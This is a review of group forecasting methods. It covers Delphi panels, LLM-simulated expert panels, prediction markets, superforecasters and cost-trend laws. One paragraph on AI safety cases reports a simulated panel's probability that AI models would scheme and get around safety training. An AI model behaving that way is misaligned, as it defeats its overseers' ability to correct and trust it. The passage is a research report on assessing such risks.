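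## Whether more rounds or live feedback improve accuracy

Lugar asked his experts only once. The organisers of a Delphi panel show the experts one another's answers and then ask again. This feedback can bring the answers closer together and the median closer to the truth. Organisers can see whether agreement has increased as soon as the new answers arrive, but they can't tell whether accuracy has improved until the outcome is known.

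Suppose five experts expect an event in 2025, 2028, 2030, 2035 and 2050, and after feedback they answer 2029, 2030, 2030, 2031 and 2033. Their answers now span four years instead of 25, but the median is still 2030. If the event happens in 2040, the median is ten years too early in both rounds, although the panel looks much more certain in the second.

### RAND's tests

In 1968 Dalkey and others at RAND tested both effects on paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. The students estimated figures they did not know, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965 or the number of women marines at the end of the Second World War. They then saw the median and quartiles of the group's answers and answered again.

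Because forecasting differs from estimating a fact, *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (Dalkey and Brown, 1971) repeated the test with predictions. In May 1969, 151 students in eight groups forecast economic, demographic and political figures up to about six months ahead. The researchers later found usable correct answers for 32 of the 40 questions. The table counts each group's forecast for each question separately.

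| Group median after feedback | Facts (1968) | Predictions (1969) |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 89 (40%) | 45 (35%) |
| Unchanged | 80 (36%) | 69 (54%) |
| Less accurate | 51 (23%) | 14 (11%) |
| Share of changes that were improvements | 64% | 76% |

Feedback therefore helped more often than it did harm, but the typical improvement was tiny. RAND measured the error as a ratio, so that an estimate of twice the true figure counted the same as an estimate of half:

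$$\text{error} = \left|\ln\frac{\text{group median}}{\text{true answer}}\right|$$

Among the groups that gave a single estimate for each prediction, the average error fell from 1.00 to 0.96, which means the median was typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7 before feedback and 2.6 afterwards. Comparable groups in the factual experiments improved by about the same proportion.

The students' agreement grew much faster than their accuracy. On 29 of the 32 prediction questions, the error became larger relative to the spread of answers, typically by a factor of 1.8. Since the error itself hardly changed, the spread must have fallen by nearly half. Dalkey and Brown call this overconvergence. It made the final spread a more misleading guide to the group's likely error than the first-round spread.

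The group's predictions tended to be further from the truth when its members' first-round answers varied widely. The correlation between the spread of those answers and the group's error was 0.63 for predictions, but only 0.39 for factual questions.

These experiments are good evidence that feedback can improve a median, but not that it will improve a 30-year forecast by experts. Four groups answered each prediction question, so the 128 results in the table are not independent. Because every group in the 1969 test received feedback, some of the gain may have come from thinking about the question twice.

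Later experiments support the same conclusion. Rowe and Wright's 1999 review of controlled comparisons found that Delphi groups did better than a statistical average of separate answers in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. Against ordinary discussion groups, Delphi did better in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured ways of running a group. These counts don't measure the size of the gains, and many of the studies, like RAND's, used students and simple factual questions. The gains are not always small, however. In the US intelligence agencies' forecasting tournament, a second round brought a 23% gain.

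### Why a second answer might be better

Dalkey explained much of the improvement by dividing each group into "holdouts", who kept their first answer, and "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts tended to start closer to the truth. The swingers moved towards the group's answer, which pulled the group towards the holdouts.

Suppose the true answer is 100. Half the group estimates 110 and the other, less knowledgeable half estimates 200, so the average is 155. If the first half keeps its estimate and the second half moves to 155, the average falls to 132.5. The group becomes more accurate even though nobody has learned anything about the subject. But if the second half keeps its estimate and the first half moves to 155, the average rises to 177.5 and the group becomes less accurate.

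The mechanism works only if the people who hold firm tend to know more than those who revise their estimates. That was true of students estimating everyday quantities, but there is less reason to expect it of experts forecasting a technology 30 years ahead. These experts have rarely found out whether their earlier forecasts came true, and some will hold firm because they have spent their careers on the technology.

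The difference between holdouts and swingers did not explain all of the improvement. When Dalkey compared people whose answers were equally far from the median, those further from the truth tended to revise more, as if they had relevant knowledge that they had not used the first time. But the median had a much stronger influence. The further people were from it, the more likely they were to change their answers, and many moved straight to the nearest quartile. When a group's first median was very accurate, revisions tended to make it worse.

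The RAND experiments also provide little evidence that going beyond two rounds improves accuracy. In one of them, ten graduate students answered 20 questions, half of them through four rounds of questionnaires. Their answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse after that. The students had also begun exchanging reasons, which might have caused the decline. In a separate test with a control group, Dalkey found that writing and circulating reasons did not increase accuracy.

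Results from students guessing the number of telephones in Africa are weak evidence against asking experts for reasons, because the students had little private information to exchange. An engineer who knows that a prototype failed last month can tell the panel something that would change a sensible forecast. Sharing reasons may help when they contain facts like this, but probably not when they only add more opinions.

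### Wishful thinking

Panellists may also predict early dates for things they want to happen, which is called desirability bias. If the whole panel shares a hope, the first median will be too early, and feedback will reassure the experts that they are right. Anonymity does not prevent this, because nobody is hiding a different opinion.

Repeated rounds can fail to correct a mistake that panelists share, as an early RAND panel shows. Helmer asked seven people to forecast the 1952 US presidential election. According to Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), they had converged on Adlai Stevenson by the fourth round, but Dwight Eisenhower won easily. The panelists may have wanted Stevenson to win or may have misjudged the voters, and a single result is not enough to tell which.

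Organisers can look for desirability bias by asking how much each expert wants an event and comparing the answers with the dates they forecast. Earlier dates for desirable events would suggest bias but not prove it, because people work on technologies they want and governments fund them, so those technologies may arrive sooner. A better test would check whether wanted technologies arrive later than forecast more often than unwanted ones do.

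### Sackman's critique

Sackman's report, written at RAND, is the best-known attack on Delphi. Sackman examined about 150 studies and recommended that companies and governments stop using conventional Delphi until someone had validated it experimentally.

One complaint was that the questions were too vague to have right answers. An expert asked when "mass information utilities" will become commonplace could think of printed books and answer "the sixteenth century". Others could think of the telephone, radio, television or home computers and give later dates, some beyond 2000.

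Sackman also thought that organisers defined expertise too loosely. They can easily fill a panel with colleagues and their acquaintances, and in many of the experiments Sackman reviewed, experts and laypeople gave indistinguishable answers.

The experts on a panel may not think very hard about their answers. Sackman, a panellist in a Bell Canada study of future home communications, answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds per question, and had no confidence in the answers. The organisers had suggested spending no more than an hour.

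These problems are serious but not specific to Delphi. A one-round survey with the same vague questions, the same experts and the same time limit would be no better. Organisers can fix many of these problems by defining the event, checking the experts' qualifications and asking fewer questions.

Assessors have now judged thousands of topics from Japanese Delphi surveys, so Sackman was wrong that the accuracy of most Delphi items cannot be measured. But they marked many of these topics as "partly realised", in part because of the vague wording that Sackman complained about.

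The objection specific to Delphi is that feedback can produce agreement by suggestion. Sackman compares a Delphi to a 1936 experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. In a dark room, a fixed point of light seems to drift, and people on their own give very different estimates of how far it moves. When they hear one another's estimates, they soon settle on similar figures.

The comparison explains why a panel might converge without learning anything, but not why RAND's medians moved towards the truth more often than away from it. Suggestion alone should move them in either direction equally often. A reasonable reading of both sets of experiments is that feedback carries some useful information but also produces a good deal more agreement than that information justifies.

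Sackman uses another experiment, by McGregor in 1938, to show how easily numbers can influence a forecast. McGregor asked people to predict the membership of the US Communist Party in 1936.

| What people knew about past membership | Middle half of the predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Correct figures | 33,000 to 38,000 |
| Figures five times too high | 160,000 to 180,000 |

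The false figures produced a narrow range around a badly wrong answer. McGregor's respondents thought they had received facts, so it was sensible to rely on them, whereas a Delphi panellist who sees a median knows that it only summarises opinions. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the background material that organisers send out than about the effect of showing medians, since one wrong baseline in that material could give an entire panel the same wrong forecast.

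Sackman and Dalkey also disagreed about whether Delphi was better than ordinary discussion. Dalkey cited a 1966 experiment by Campbell in which students forecast 16 economic indicators. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 and the discussion groups on two. Sackman replied that the discussion groups had no leader and had to discuss each indicator for a fixed time, so they were a poor imitation of a well-run committee. In a 1970 study by Farquhar, face-to-face groups did much better than Delphi groups at estimating the work needed to write complex software. Which method is more accurate seems to depend on how well each group is run.

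Sackman admitted that his critique did not prove that most Delphi results were wrong. It did not cover all the published applications or systematically compare Delphi with other forecasting methods.

### Second rounds in national surveys

In large national surveys, even the convergence is uncertain. Yokoo and Koshiba found it in Japan's tenth survey, but Sokolov and colleagues, who examined surveys from Japan, Germany, Britain and Russia, usually found the reverse, which they describe as unexpected.

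Sokolov and colleagues also found that experts' ratings of the topics' importance shifted systematically between rounds. They call this a bias, but the experts could also have reconsidered, or the group of respondents could have changed. There is no true importance score to check the ratings against, so the result cannot show whether the second round made them better or worse.

Forecast dates can be checked against outcomes, but the evidence on whether a second round improves them is mixed. In the second round of Japan's tenth survey, some topics received later dates, which were probably more accurate because earlier Japanese panels had been too optimistic. But Niyazov and colleagues found that accuracy for transport was slightly lower in the second round. Neither result is strong enough to show that a second round reliably improves long-range dates.

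### Real-Time Delphi

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) cites Gordon's estimate that a three-round Delphi usually takes three to four months. Real-Time Delphi, which Gordon helped to develop, removes the waiting between rounds. The organisers put the questions on a website, where each expert enters an answer, usually with a reason, and sees the group's current median and other experts' reasons. Experts can change their answers immediately or return later, when more people have replied. On the closing date, the organisers calculate the final median from each person's latest answer.

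With live feedback, the first few experts to answer may sway everyone who answers later. Suppose the first two both say 2030. Five others would each say 2040 on their own, but they see the current median first and move halfway towards it.

| Expert | Own opinion | Median on the screen | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 2030 | None | 2030 |
| Third | 2040 | 2030 | 2035 |
| Fourth | 2040 | 2030 | 2035 |
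| Fifth | 2040 | 2032.5 | 2036.25 |
| Sixth | 2040 | 2035 | 2037.5 |
| Seventh | 2040 | 2035 | 2037.5 |

The final median is 2035. It would have been 2040 in a conventional first round, where nobody sees the others' answers. Two of the seven experts moved the forecast by five years because they logged in first. This distortion may shrink if the experts return and revise their answers, but the early answers will already have affected the median they see.

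The halfway rule is only an illustration, but Dalkey's students show that seeing the median can strongly influence people's estimates. Organisers can avoid most of the problem by hiding the group's answer until each expert has entered a first estimate. They should also save those first estimates. Without them, nobody can later compare the independent median with the revised one to see whether the live feedback helped.

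Faster surveys and lower dropout rates are advantages, but they are not evidence of accuracy. Getting the same median from Real-Time Delphi and a conventional Delphi is not evidence either, since both could be wrong by ten years. The long-range panels with the best-known scores, including RAND's in 1964 and Japan's, used fixed rounds, so their records cannot show how well Real-Time Delphi forecasts.

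### Panels of language models

Some researchers have replaced the experts with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They tell each copy of a model to play a different expert, then collect the answers and send each copy a summary of them. This makes experiments on feedback much easier to run, because researchers can ask hundreds of questions and rerun the same panel under different conditions.

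Bertolotti and Mari (2025), in *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, used this approach to explore the future of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They ran 12 panels for five rounds each, with five or 15 simulated experts per panel. Each expert was a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with a randomly chosen nationality, education and experience. Another copy, the "organising agent", turned their answers into new questions.

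All 12 panels raised international tension and the need for collaboration, and 11 raised economic inequality. The simulated experts also proposed "AI embassies" and an international fund for AI development. These are mostly recommendations or broad possibilities without dates or probabilities, so they can't be scored as forecasts. The repeated themes also don't independently confirm one another, because every panel used the same model and similar questions. The model's knowledge ended in October 2023, more than a year before the experiment, which is a long time in this field.

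Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tested a larger panel on forecasts that could be checked. They created 50 simulated experts, again from GPT-4o mini, and assigned them 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel answered 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus on many subjects, all of which had appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff and had since been resolved.

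In each round, the simulated experts gave a probability and then saw a summary of the group's answers. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final forecast gave more weight to experts whose answers had changed least between rounds. This assumes that steadier experts know more, as they did among Dalkey's students. But the simulated experts were 50 copies of the same model, so an expert may be steady mostly by chance.

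On these 100 questions, the simulated panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on Metaculus, even though the humans could use more recent information. It also gave less extreme probabilities. Calibration alone does not show that its forecasts were better, and Barrett and colleagues report no Brier score for the comparison. They also do not compare the first round with the last, so the test does not show whether the feedback helped.

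Barrett and colleagues then used the panel to judge possible weaknesses in a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to release. For example, the panel gave a 67% probability that developers would have incentives not to shut a system down, and a 19% probability that models would scheme and get around safety training. The standard deviations were only four to seven points. They take this as a sign of consistency, but the panel normally keeps going until the standard deviation is below ten, so it will usually end with a small one. There are also no clear outcomes against which to score these probabilities.

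Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested the effect of feedback directly. They gave 202 resolved Metaculus questions to groups of three AI models. Each model made its own forecast, read the others' forecasts and reasoning, and then answered again. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others contained three copies of one model. They also varied whether all three received the same background information. They measured accuracy with log loss, which, like the Brier score, is lower for better forecasts.

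| Group | Background information | Log loss before feedback | Log loss after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Same | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Different models | Different | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Copies of one model | Same | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Copies of one model | Different | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Groups of different models improved by a little over 4%, while groups of copies got slightly worse. Only the change in the first row was statistically significant (p = 0.017), and that evidence is weaker because it was one of four comparisons. The gain was also small in practical terms. A forecaster who always gave the actual outcome a probability of about 61% would have a log loss of 0.501, and raising that probability to about 62% would lower the loss to 0.481.

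The pattern makes sense, though the evidence is not conclusive. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so exchanging answers provides little basis for revising them. A human panel drawn from a single profession or institute could have a milder version of this problem.

Feedback can also hide how uncertain a panel of simulated experts is. Lorenz and Fritz simulated five cybersecurity experts who estimated the effects of AI on ransomware attacks. When the experts ran on the same model, their first answers differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and feedback reduced this to 0.5. When the same expert ran on different models, its answers differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 afterwards. A reader who saw only one panel would find its members almost unanimous and miss the disagreement between models. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by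 both that disagreement and the spread of first-round answers.

One of their questions also shows how feedback can fail to correct a misunderstanding. The simulated experts had to estimate how much a victim would pay in a successful ransomware attack, assuming that the victim paid. The background material gave a typical payment of $550,000 and said that 30% of victims paid. In each panel, four of the five experts multiplied these figures and started from $165,000, the average across all victims, including those who paid nothing. The second round did not correct the mistake, since most of the panel shared it. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, the estimates from one model, GPT-5.1, came within 6% of a human panel's median.

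## Delphi compared with prediction markets and superforecasters

Delphi panels, prediction markets and prediction polls all pool a group's knowledge. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007) compared Delphi with markets in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, but knew of no evidence on which was more accurate. Only a few experiments have tested this since, so much of the comparison has to be indirect.

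### Direct comparisons

Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, 11 for each method. Most groups had four to six members. In a nominal group, people write down their own estimates, discuss them face to face and then estimate again in private. Each group estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000, given that it had been 4.1% in 1900.

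| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Delphi, two rounds | 5.62 |
| Nominal group | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 |
| Ordinary meeting | 7.21 |

None of the overall differences was statistically significant, but with only 11 groups per method, this does not show that the methods are equally good. The results for individual questions slightly favour Delphi. The Delphi groups did significantly better than the meetings on two questions and significantly worse on none, while the markets did worse than the meetings on three and better on none. Delphi was also the only method that significantly improved on the average of its members' own first estimates.

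The conditions put the markets at a disadvantage. Each had only a handful of traders, who could not explain their trades and found their method more difficult than the other students found theirs. A market's main advantage is that its price can change as soon as someone trades on news, but no news arrives during a one-hour session about the year 2000.

Estimating a known fact tests how well a method combines what people half remember, not how well they can judge how the world will change. Like RAND's students, these students had little private information to exchange. Graefe and Armstrong cite earlier research suggesting that people's calibration on general-knowledge questions is a poor guide to their calibration on forecasts. RAND's students did gain about as much from feedback on predictions as on facts, but those predictions ran only about six months ahead.

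A 2007 field experiment used real long-range questions but did not measure accuracy. The questions came from a Real-Time Delphi that a European foresight project was running with 288 experts on the future of media and entertainment. Graefe (2009), in *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, turned five of the Delphi's 36 topics into play-money markets, one with 18 active experts and one with 20 active students. One topic was that people would buy more than 20% of all books in electronic form. Traders bet on whether each development would happen by 2010, between 2011 and 2020, later, or never.

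Graefe could not wait for the outcomes, so the prizes went to the traders whose contracts were worth the most at the Delphi panel's percentages. A trader who expected the panel to be wrong therefore had a reason to bet on the panel's estimate instead of their own. In both markets, the correlation between the final prices and the panel's percentages was 0.6. Graefe and Weinhardt conclude in *Long-Term Forecasting with Prediction Markets* that markets provide "similar results" to Delphi.

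On average, the experts' prices differed from the panel's percentages by 109% of the panel's figure, and the students' by 124%, partly because traders overpriced the outcomes that the panel thought unlikely. Even a perfect match would have shown only that traders can guess a panel's answers. The periods up to 2020 have ended, so someone could now score both methods against what happened, after deciding which countries to count and whether to measure book sales by number or by value.

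### Delphi-style groups in the intelligence tournament

US intelligence agencies funded a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, in which five research teams forecast hundreds of political, economic and military events. One team ran both a prediction market and small Delphi-style groups. *The Intelligence Game* (Wintle, Mascaro and colleagues, 2012) reports the first year's results for seven groups of six to ten people, four in Australia and three in the United States.

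For each question, such as whether Australia would formally transfer uranium to India by a given date, participants gave their highest and lowest plausible probabilities and then a best guess. They saw the rest of the group's answers, discussed them by email and answered again in private. The organisers averaged the second answers and compared the Brier scores of these averages with those of a baseline, the simple average of forecasts from a separate pool of forecasters.

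| Forecasts | Improvement on the baseline | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| US Delphi-style groups | 10% | From the tournament |
| The team's prediction market | 47% | From the tournament |
| Australian Delphi-style groups | 51% | Others, chosen to resemble the tournament's |

The two sets of Delphi-style groups used the same method but ended 41 percentage points apart, so something other than the method must have had a large effect. Wintle and colleagues suggest that this was diversity, since they had balanced the Australian groups by age, gender, discipline and occupation. They had not yet tested this idea.

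Differences between the questions are another possible explanation. Suppose 20% of the events happen in one set of questions and 9% in another. On the 0-to-1 scale, a forecaster who always answers with the set's base rate scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 on the first set and 0.09 × 0.91 = 0.08 on the second. The score halves even though the forecaster knows nothing about any particular event. Wintle and colleagues matched the Australian questions to the tournament's by time, structure and context, but they could not be sure that the questions were equally difficult.

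The fairer comparison is therefore between the US groups and the market, since both forecast tournament questions, and the market did much better. But this is one result from three small groups that answered three to five questions a month. It also doesn't test a classical Delphi with experts, because the participants could identify themselves and talk directly to one another, and they needed only an interest in world affairs to join.

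Among people who revised their answers, second-round answers were 23% more accurate than first-round answers. If half the answers had stayed the same, and both halves had started out equally accurate, the gain across all answers would have been about 12%. Some of the gain may have come from news between the rounds or from thinking about the question twice. Wintle and colleagues think the improvement was larger than a second thought alone would bring, but they had no control group that answered twice without discussion.

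### Forecasting which findings replicate

Some of the same researchers developed the procedure into the IDEA protocol, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* lists its uses in conservation, biosecurity and intelligence analysis. The best accuracy data come from forecasts of replication, in which people predict whether a new study will confirm a published finding. These questions have clear answers, and researchers don't have to wait decades for them.

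In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) gave 25 published claims to five groups of five people. The participants read each paper, estimated the probability that its claim would replicate, discussed it face to face and estimated again in private. Their forecasts were on the correct side of 50% for 84% of the claims. With only 25 claims, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 94%.

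The replications had already taken place, so some participants may have known the answers. Wintle and colleagues left out ten claims that had received media attention and asked anyone confident of an outcome to stay out of the discussion. They also found that participants who gave a wider range of reasons were more accurate. With 25 participants this is only suggestive, but it supports Rowe and Wright's advice to collect reasons from every panellist.

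Wintle and colleagues also list the success rates of markets and simple surveys in earlier replication projects.

| Replication project | Prediction market | Simple survey |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 71% | 58% |
| Psychology, Many Labs 2 | 75% | 67% |
| Experimental economics | 61% | 61% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 86% | 86% |

The markets did better than the surveys twice and tied twice. The 84% for the IDEA groups is near the top of this range, but each project used different claims, and some sets were probably easier than others.

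A larger comparison, part of the US-funded research programme SCORE, found hardly any difference between Delphi-style groups and a prediction market. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, the groups had a success rate of 76% and the market had 78%. Each figure comes from the measure on which that method did best, so both somewhat overstate performance. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of the programme's 274 claims replicated. Someone who always predicted replication would have been right 55% of the time, so both methods seem to have added information. On 274 claims, a gap of two percentage points would be about five claims.

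SCORE also tested three automated systems. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) found that they could not distinguish the claims that replicated from those that didn't. The researchers had designed the systems to predict what human experts would say about each claim, using methods such as simulated markets. The systems' failure is therefore weak evidence about how well today's general-purpose language models can forecast.

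### What superforecasters add

The Good Judgment Project, another team in the intelligence tournament, ran randomised experiments on several ingredients of Delphi, though it did not run a Delphi itself. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that assigned people to forecast alone, to forecast alone after seeing the distribution of other people's forecasts, or to work in teams that exchanged news and arguments. Some people in each condition also took a 45-minute course in probability. The table gives average individual Brier scores in the first year, on the 0-to-2 scale, for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question.

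| How people worked | No training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Alone, but shown the crowd's forecasts | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| In a team | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The second row is closest to Delphi feedback given without reasons. Seeing the crowd's forecasts lowered the average score by 3% to 6%, while teamwork lowered it by about 17%. People chose which questions to answer, which could distort these raw averages, but the order was the same after Mellers and colleagues adjusted for it. A Delphi panel that exchanges written reasons probably falls somewhere between the second row and the third.

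These scores are for individuals, but a Delphi panel's forecast is the median of its members' answers. Discussion can make each member more accurate while making their errors more alike, so fewer errors cancel out when the organisers combine the answers. The group's forecast may therefore improve less than the individual scores in the table.

Selection made the largest difference. After the first year, the project put 60 of its best performers, the top 2%, into five elite teams and called them superforecasters. In the second year, their average score in the same middle period was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for ordinary teams with probability training. Their scores did not slip back towards the average, as they would have if their first-year results had been mere luck. They also worked harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 for ordinary teams, and had better colleagues, and the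 experiment cannot separate these advantages from their skill.

Few Delphi organisers select people in this way, and a panel that forecasts 20 years ahead has no recent scores to go by.

### Markets against polls

Superforecasters worked in prediction polls, so their success could have come from the forecasters or from the polling system. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd prediction systems*, separated these two effects by comparing four crowds on the same 136 questions in the tournament's final season. The scores are again on the 0-to-2 scale.

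| Crowd | Prediction market | Team prediction poll |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (122 and 139 people) | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| Other forecasters (404 and 430 people) | 0.215 | 0.203 |

The superforecasters' crowds scored about 21% better than the other crowds, although they were less than a third of the size. The difference between markets and polls was smaller and not statistically significant. The superforecasters' advantage came entirely from distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, since the other crowds were about as well calibrated. Many superforecasters chose their own system or stayed in the kind they already knew, so their assignment to the market or the poll was not fully random.

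An earlier experiment, reported in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, covered more than 2,400 people and 261 events, and showed that whether polls or markets are more accurate depends on how organisers combine the poll forecasts. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the forecasts, but team polls beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then adjusted the result. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) also asked traders to state their own probabilities. When combined well, these were at least as accurate as the prices the same traders had set.

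The last step, the adjustment, pushes the average away from 50%:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\bar{p}^{\,a}}{\bar{p}^{\,a} + (1-\bar{p})^{a}}$$

Here *p̄* is the weighted average and *a* is a number the researchers estimate from earlier seasons. For the large crowd, *a* was 1.5, which turns an average of 70% into about 78%. The researchers make this adjustment because people who each hold a different piece of the evidence tend to be cautious, although their combined evidence may justify more confidence. For the superforecasters, *a* was lower, at 1.32. Applying the same adjustment to a Delphi panel would be risky, because its members may share most of their information and feedback has already drawn their answers together.

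Weighting the answers mattered less than choosing the right people. The simple average of the superforecasters' answers scored 15% better than the large crowd's answers did after statistical adjustment.

*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared a prediction market with the kind of expert consensus that governments already use. The study took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports, each reflecting the agreed view of analysts from several agencies. Experienced analysts read the reports and estimated the probabilities they implied. Prices in the intelligence agencies' internal prediction market were closer to the outcome than these estimates by 0.114 on average, the difference between forecasting 70% and about 81% for an event that happens.

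That is a large gap, but the market had two advantages. Its prices were taken on the days the readers gave their estimates, sometimes months after the report, so traders could use later news. The forecasts in the reports were also not written to answer such precise questions. The study does not show how the same specialists would have done in a Delphi, where each would have stated a probability.

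### The missing test on long-range technology

No published trial seems to have compared superforecasters with a classical Delphi panel on long-range technology forecasts. There is little direct evidence even on the broader question of whether top forecasters beat specialists. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* describes a search that found no study comparing the two groups among those funded by the intelligence tournament's programme. Some of the search's useful leads came from markets on films and US Supreme Court cases.

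The superforecasters' advantage may not carry over to 20-year forecasts. The median question in the tournament stayed open for 82 days, and a 20-year forecast covers a period about 90 times as long. Over a few months, a careful forecaster can start from how often similar events happen, follow the news and make frequent small changes. These methods help less when the outcome depends on discoveries that nobody has made. A specialist's knowledge of the technical obstacles might matter more in those cases, but specialists in the Japanese surveys often underestimated such obstacles, which is some reason to doubt it.

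Markets have hardly any long-range record either. In 2009, traders on the Foresight Exchange, a play-money market, gave a 20% chance that a private tourist would land on the Moon by the start of 2025. None did, but that is a single outcome. Graefe describes an analysis of 161 contracts on that site, which found that prices closely matched how often the events happened, but those prices came from only 30 days before the outcomes were known.

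Long-range forecasts by AI are also hard to evaluate. Even if a language model matches professional forecasters on questions that close within months, that doesn't show how well it can predict when a technology 20 years away will arrive. Researchers can't easily test it on old questions, because its training text may include the answers.

A fair trial would give the same dated items to a Delphi panel of specialists, a team of superforecasters and an AI model on the same day, and would save every first answer. Some items should be due within two or three years to provide early results, though these would be only a partial guide to the accuracy of the 20-year forecasts.

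### Choosing a method

For a question with a clear outcome within about a year, the evidence favours a prediction poll of people with good records that gives more weight to recent forecasts. An organisation without such people can find them by scoring a larger group's forecasts for a season. Atanasov and colleagues found that markets and polls were equally good at identifying them.

A prediction market is a reasonable alternative to a Delphi panel when many people will trade and news arrives often. If there are few traders, the market should use an automated dealer that is always ready to buy or sell. In a randomised test with more than 1,300 forecasters, Atanasov and colleagues found that markets with such a dealer were more accurate than markets in which traders had to find one another, especially on questions that attracted little trading.

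Real-money markets are less suitable for distant events, because traders have to tie up their money. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 20 years if a technology exists by then, and a trader thinks the chance is 50%. If the same money could earn 4% a year elsewhere, the contract is worth only

$$\frac{0.5}{1.04^{20}} \approx \$0.23$$

Anyone who read the price as a probability would think the trader put the chance at 23%. The organisers can correct this by paying interest on the stakes, but they still have to persuade people to trade contracts that may not pay out for decades.

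Delphi is more useful than a prediction market when only five to 20 people know the subject, when each may hold different information, or when the reader needs to see the forecasters' reasons. It is also easier to keep confidential, and nobody profits from a disaster. Green and colleagues recall that the US Defense Department's research agency once announced a market on events such as terrorist attacks and changes of regime in the Middle East, but the plan lasted one day.

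Delphi can handle questions that nobody will ever be able to score, such as which risks deserve more research, because no payout depends on the outcome. This makes a Delphi panel easier to run than a prediction market for long-range technology, but it does not make the forecasts more accurate. Organisers can borrow from forecasting tournaments by training the panellists, asking them for probabilities and including some people with good forecasting records alongside the specialists.

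## Delphi compared with trend extrapolation

Researchers can test trend extrapolation by hindcasting, which means hiding the later data, extending the earlier trend and comparing the result with what happened. This doesn't work for a Delphi panel, because its members already know the outcomes. Hindcasting has produced thousands of scored forecasts of technology costs, some of them 20 years ahead. Prediction markets and superforecasters have almost no record over periods that long. But hindcasting needs years of measurements, which many technologies on Delphi questionnaires don't have.

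### Two simple models

Moore's law takes its name from Gordon Moore of Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, the cost of a technology changes by a constant percentage each year:

$$p_t = p_0\,e^{\mu t}$$

Here *p*₀ is the starting cost, *t* is the number of years and *μ* is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when costs fall. If *μ* is −0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5% a year and halves roughly every seven years.

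Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, links cost to cumulative production:

$$p = p_0\left(\frac{Q}{Q_0}\right)^{-w}$$

*Q* is the total number of units ever made, *Q*₀ is that total at the start, and *w* measures how quickly costs fall. Every doubling of *Q* cuts the cost by the same percentage, called the learning rate. If *w* is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%, so a product that costs $100 will cost $80 after one doubling and $64 after two.

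*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six laws for extrapolating trends on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The paper also forecast that solar electricity would cost about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. The world average for large new solar plants that year was about 6 cents.

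Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart when production grows steadily. If cumulative production rises by 30% a year, a learning rate of 20% lowers the cost by about 8% a year, the same kind of constant yearly decline that Moore's law predicts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that Wright's law is only slightly more accurate, and that when one law makes a large error, the other usually errs in the same direction. Agreement between their forecasts is therefore little reason for extra confidence.

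Wright's law also requires a forecast of future production. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) projects that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040, assuming that the amount launched keeps growing by about 13% a year.

### From past scatter to an error range

Costs rarely follow a smooth line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat each year's change as the average trend plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so an unexpected price rise this year makes the cost higher in every later year too. The variance of the forecast error, measured on the logarithm of the cost, is roughly

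$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

*K* is the standard deviation of past yearly changes, *τ* is the horizon in years and *m* is the number of yearly changes in the data. The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated slope of the trend, which affects the forecast more at longer horizons.

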